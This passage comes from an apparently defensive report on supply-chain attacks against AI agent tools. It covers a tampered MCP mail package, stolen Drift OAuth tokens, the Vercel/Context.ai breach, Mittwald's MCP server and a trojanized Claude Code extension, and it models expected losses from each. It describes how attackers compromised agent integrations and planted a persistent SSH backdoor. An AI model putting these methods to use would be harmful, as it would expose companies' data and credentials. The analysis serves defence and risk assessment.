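Re-approval would have helped a company that had pinned a clean version, because a reviewer comparing 1.0.15 with 1.0.16 would have had very little to read. The reviewer would have had to check the code, since the added line was not in the tool's definition. A seven-day waiting period would have ended on 24 September, two days before the database entry, so the short waits that block most attacks on popular packages would probably have let this one through.

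A monitor could have detected the extra recipient in the mail service's log of sent messages, but not in the tool's responses. Koi advises users to search their logs for the developer's address. A company that routinely compared the recipients in that log with those in its agent's calls could have found the extra one on the first day.

Permission limits would have stopped the copying only if they applied to mail after it left the package. A rule on the agent's calls would have failed, because the package added the recipient after receiving the call. A relay that accepted only customers' addresses would have blocked the copy, provided the company's mail had to pass through it. A send-only token would have kept the package from reading older mail, but not from copying new messages as it sent them.

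### Tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Drift is the sales software firm Salesloft's AI chatbot, which companies put on their websites. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own customers. Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

Attackers had access to Salesloft's account on the code-hosting site GitHub from March to June 2025. According to the company, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they downloaded code, added a guest user and explored Salesloft's systems, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens.

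Google security analysts Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers exported data from customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. The attackers first counted the records of each type, such as customer accounts and support cases, and then downloaded them. One query was for up to 10,000 support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and for access keys to other services. A password pasted into a support request could therefore expose a system that had no connection to Drift.

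On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) notes, did not mention that the tokens had been stolen. Google warned the public on 26 August, 18 days after the first theft. Salesloft still believed then that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. Two days later Google advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially compromised, because the attackers had also read email in a very small number of Google accounts.

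Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. According to The Hacker News (2025), 22 companies had confirmed they were affected by the time Salesloft traced the breach to its GitHub account in September. Neither number is a count of organizations that lost data, and companies may have good reasons not to come forward.

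The published accounts mention no change to the chatbot. The attackers did not need to change it, because they could use its tokens from their own computers, so re-approval would have had no altered definition or package to block. An onboarding review would have confirmed that Salesloft was a real company with a real product. A contract could have required faster notice, but Salesloft first had to find out what had happened before it could notify customers.

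Monitoring had a better chance of catching the theft if it covered Salesforce. A gateway would have recorded nothing, because the attackers never passed through it. Salesforce's own logs recorded connections through the anonymizing network Tor and from unfamiliar programs, and those logs survived even though the attackers deleted the jobs that had run their queries. An automatic block on bulk exports from a new address might have stopped the theft at a given company within minutes.

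A token with narrower permissions would have reduced the loss even at a company with no monitoring. A website chatbot may need to create a sales lead, but it rarely needs to export every support case. A company could also have accepted Drift's token only from Drift's own network addresses, although this would not stop an attacker working from inside Drift's systems. In the email thefts, Google found that the attackers could reach only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, and no others in the same organization.

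### "Allow All" at Vercel

In 2026, an attacker got into the systems of Vercel, which hosts web applications for other companies, through a tool Vercel had never approved. A Vercel employee had signed up for AI Office Suite, a consumer product from the start-up Context.ai whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the employee used a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, and that Vercel's Google settings apparently allowed this. Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so no contract required the start-up to tell Vercel about a breach.

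Trend Micro traces the attack to a malware infection at Context.ai in about February, though statements from Context.ai and Vercel don't mention the infection. In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its cloud systems. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the consumer product. Only in April, after Vercel shared its findings, did Context.ai realize that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to the product's users.

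The attacker used one of these tokens to take over the employee's Google account and then their Vercel account. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker moved from there into the company's internal systems and read customers' environment variables, the settings where an application keeps things like database passwords. Vercel says the attack affected a "limited subset" of its customers and later adds a small number of accounts, but it gives no total. With GitHub, Microsoft and others, it confirmed that nobody had tampered with the software packages it publishes. It closed the case on 16 October.

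Vercel's customers can mark a variable as sensitive, which protects its value from being read later. The attacker was already inside Vercel's systems but read only variables without that mark. The mark therefore probably saved many customers from having to replace their most important passwords.

The attacker had the tokens for at least 19 days, from the end of March or earlier to 19 April, when both companies published statements. Context.ai had responded promptly to the intrusion and brought in outside experts, but it missed the part that affected Vercel.

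A careful onboarding process alone would not have helped, because the employee bypassed it. The attack would have failed at the sign-up page if Google's settings had blocked any outside application that the company had not reviewed. Re-approval would not have helped either, because there was no approved version to compare with. A monthly check of all connected applications might have found one whose maker had just closed it down, a good reason to revoke its token.

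Vercel couldn't monitor the supplier because it didn't know it had this supplier. It could have watched for unusual use of the employee's account, but it describes the attacker as fast and familiar with its systems, so it would have had to respond to an alert just as quickly. Blocking unreviewed applications would have made the most difference, followed by limiting permissions. A token restricted to a few documents would have been far less useful for taking over an account.

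### Mittwald's hosted MCP server

Mittwald, a German web hosting company, offered an official MCP server so that customers' AI assistants could manage their websites. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) gives a timeline of the attack from the company's own report. An attacker first tested a flaw in the server on 21 October 2026, then spent several days behaving like an ordinary customer. On 27 October the attacker registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November and switched the server off.

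During those eight days, the attacker read the session tokens of customers who had used the MCP server. A service issues a session token after a user logs in, so someone who steals one needs neither the password nor the second login step. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports that each token gave access to every project its owner could open.

Mittwald counts 56 compromised customer projects. It has found no sign that the attacker published customers' data. It tells affected customers privately whether anyone copied their files, databases or mailboxes, so the total loss is not public. The cause is not public either. Martin (2026) writes in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. On 13 November the MCP server was still offline and the company had not published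 its full analysis.

A customer could have done every onboarding check correctly and still lost data. The supplier was genuine, and customers seldom have permission to probe a provider's server for flaws. Nothing suggests that the tool definitions changed, so a rule requiring re-approval after such changes would not have applied either.

A customer's gateway would have missed the intrusion for the same reason as in the Drift thefts, since the attacker logged in to Mittwald directly. But the customer could have monitored the hosting account. Mittwald advises affected customers to look for remote-login users they didn't create, and software could have checked for them every hour.

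Limiting what each token could access would probably have helped most. Many of Mittwald's customers are agencies that look after other businesses' websites. If an agency manages thirty clients' sites through one login, a stolen token exposes all thirty, so using a separate login for each client would limit the damage to one. Cornelißen recommends asking other providers whether they can restrict a token to a single project or to read-only access. If a provider can't, the company has to create the separation itself or accept the risk.

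### An altered Claude Code extension

Cursor's extension marketplace included Anthropic's Claude Code. On 29 October, two days after the Mittwald attacker exploited the flaw, attackers placed altered copies of the extension there. This incident comes closest to the package change described at the start. Cursor's *Security notice* states that at most 5,000 users were affected and that Anthropic did not develop the malicious version.

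The altered copies were available for about eleven hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. In The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), a co-founder of the research group OpenSourceMalware warns that anyone with automatic updates on could have received the malware. These users had chosen a genuine product from its usual source, and an update could make it harmful without any further decision by them.

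The extension tried to give the attackers a permanent way to log in to the user's computer. It added their login key, set itself to restart after a reboot and sent them details of the machine, including the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. On most Windows and Mac computers, the attackers could not have logged in, because the extension didn't have the administrator rights needed to turn on the remote-login service.

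CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that attackers first obtained an access key held by Fireworks AI, a supplier that Cursor used for training and running models. The key opened a store of old records from coding agents' sessions, some of which still contained credentials. The attackers used these credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems, and they used a stolen marketplace credential to publish the altered extension. An onboarding review of Claude Code would have covered Anthropic, and perhaps Cursor, but it would have been unlikely to cover how Fireworks AI protects its keys.

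Re-approval would have kept the altered copies out, whether the company required a reviewer to accept each new version or waited a single day before installing it. The waiting periods built into package installers don't necessarily apply to an editor's extensions, so the company would have needed a separate rule for those. It would also need to check that its pinned tools don't change. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that pinned MCP servers silently downloaded new libraries in tests by the security company Corelight. Such downloads would not have mattered here, because the attackers put their code in the extension itself.

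Monitoring the developers' machines could have caught the new login key or the connection to an unknown address. A company that relied instead on the first public notice would have searched only for version 2.1.313. A later edition of the notice, Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, also lists version 2.1.312, so the first search could have missed a machine with that version.

### Chance, time and daily damage

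A simple formula shows why the four models helped in different incidents. The expected loss from a tool in a year is roughly

*L* = *p* × *T* × *D*,

where *p* is the chance that the tool or its supplier turns harmful and the harm reaches the company, *T* is the number of days until somebody stops it, and *D* is the damage per day that the tool's permissions allow.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the accounts department puts *p* for its email tool at 2%, expects to take 30 days to stop an attack, and estimates the damage at $4,000 a day. The expected loss is 0.02 × 30 × $4,000 = $2,400 a year. Halving any one factor reduces it to $1,200, and halving all three reduces it to $300.

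| Model | Factor it mainly reduces | Incident in which it had its best chance (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| One approval at onboarding | *p*, by rejecting impostors and unsuitable suppliers | postmark-mcp |
| Re-approval on change | *p*, by keeping altered definitions and packages from the agent | The Claude Code extension |
| Continuous monitoring | *T* | Salesloft Drift, with alerts in Salesforce |
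| Permission limits | *D* | Mittwald |

Vercel is missing from the last column because its best protection, blocking unreviewed applications, combines two approaches by using a permission to enforce the onboarding decision.

The models also overlap. An onboarding review can reduce *D* if the reviewer limits a tool to the access it needs, and the contract can shift some of the loss to the supplier. Monitoring that blocks a bad response before the agent reads it reduces *p* as well as *T*.

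Assuming that all three factors halve may be too optimistic, because one attack can defeat several controls at once. For example, a hosted provider that silently copies invoices gets past both re-approval and response monitoring.

The incidents give rough values for *T*, though each interval starts and ends at a different kind of event.

| Incident | Interval | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code extension | First to last availability in the marketplace | 11 hours |
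| Mittwald | First exploit to shutdown of the server | 8 days |
| postmark-mcp | Harmful release to public database entry | 9 days |
| Salesloft Drift | First known theft to revocation of the Salesforce tokens | 12 days |
| Vercel and Context.ai | Latest possible theft of the token to public statements | At least 19 days |

Yearly re-certification would almost certainly have come too late, because a review held once a year has only about a 3% chance of falling within any given 12-day period.

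The times are much longer when measured from the first intrusion at the supplier. Attackers were in Salesloft's GitHub account by the end of March at the latest, more than four and a half months before the tokens stopped working. No customers are reported to have lost Salesforce data early in that period, so Salesloft could have prevented the whole theft if it had noticed the intrusion in April.

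The formula also assumes that the damage grows steadily, which was true of postmark-mcp and false of Drift. The fake package could copy only the email that a company sent while it was installed. Drift's token opened records that companies had collected over years, and an attacker can export such a collection in hours. A better formula adds a term for stored data:

*L* = *p* × (*S* + *T* × *D*),

where *S* is the loss from everything the attacker can copy at once.

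The accounts department handles 40 invoices a day, so a tool that copies them for nine days takes 360. If monitoring stops the copying after one day, the tool takes 40, which is 89% fewer. Now suppose the tool can also open an archive of 30,000 old invoices and copies them all on the first day. Stopping it after one day instead of nine then reduces the total from 30,360 to 30,040, or about 1%. Monitoring therefore helps far less when a tool can read the archive than when it handles only current work. Cutting off access to the archive, or deleting invoices the department no longer needs, would protect far more invoices.

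Stolen credentials extend *T* beyond the day the company removes the tool. In the Drift and Vercel incidents, the attackers took passwords and keys to other systems, which keep working until somebody replaces them. Vercel warns its customers that even deleting their accounts is not enough. The company should therefore count *T* until it has replaced the last exposed credential. A list of the secrets each tool could read would let it do this sooner.

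### Incidents that nobody has reported

The public record probably makes detection look faster than it is, because the recent attacks it includes are only those that were discovered quickly. The Mittwald and Cursor attacks both took place in the second half of October 2026 and became public within weeks. An attack that began around the same time but takes a year to discover can't appear in the record until late 2027.

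The record also over-represents attacks that leave evidence outsiders can find. Koi could examine postmark-mcp because its code was on a public registry. If a hosted email provider had added the same line on its own server, no researcher could have compared the versions. The absence of known cases is weak evidence about how common such copying is, because nobody has a good method of finding it.

We also can't estimate *p* from five incidents. To do that, we would need to know how many approved tools are in use and how many turned harmful, including those that nobody caught. Each company knows how many approved tools it uses, but no one knows how many turned harmful.

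Counting the controls that victims had in place can mislead, because a control that works usually prevents the incident that would have been reported. If a reviewer at some company looked for postmark-mcp in Postmark's documentation, didn't find it and refused the request, nobody wrote a report about it. Even if every victim had an onboarding review, the reviews might be useless, or they might have protected many other companies.

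Three of the incidents allow a partial comparison, because in each the same attacker got some things and not others. At Vercel, what the attacker got depended on whether a customer had marked a variable as sensitive. In the Drift email thefts, it depended on whether a customer had connected an account, and on the developers' computers, it depended mostly on administrator rights. In all three, a permission set beforehand limited the loss after every earlier control had failed. This is firmer evidence than guessing what a control might have done, but the accounts come from Vercel, Google and Cursor, and each had an interest in stressing what stayed safe.

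The Drift thefts could support a much better test, because the same attackers targeted hundreds of organizations with different permissions and alerts during the same eleven days. Salesforce has the logs to compare how many records the attackers took from customers that had restricted Drift's access and from those that had not.
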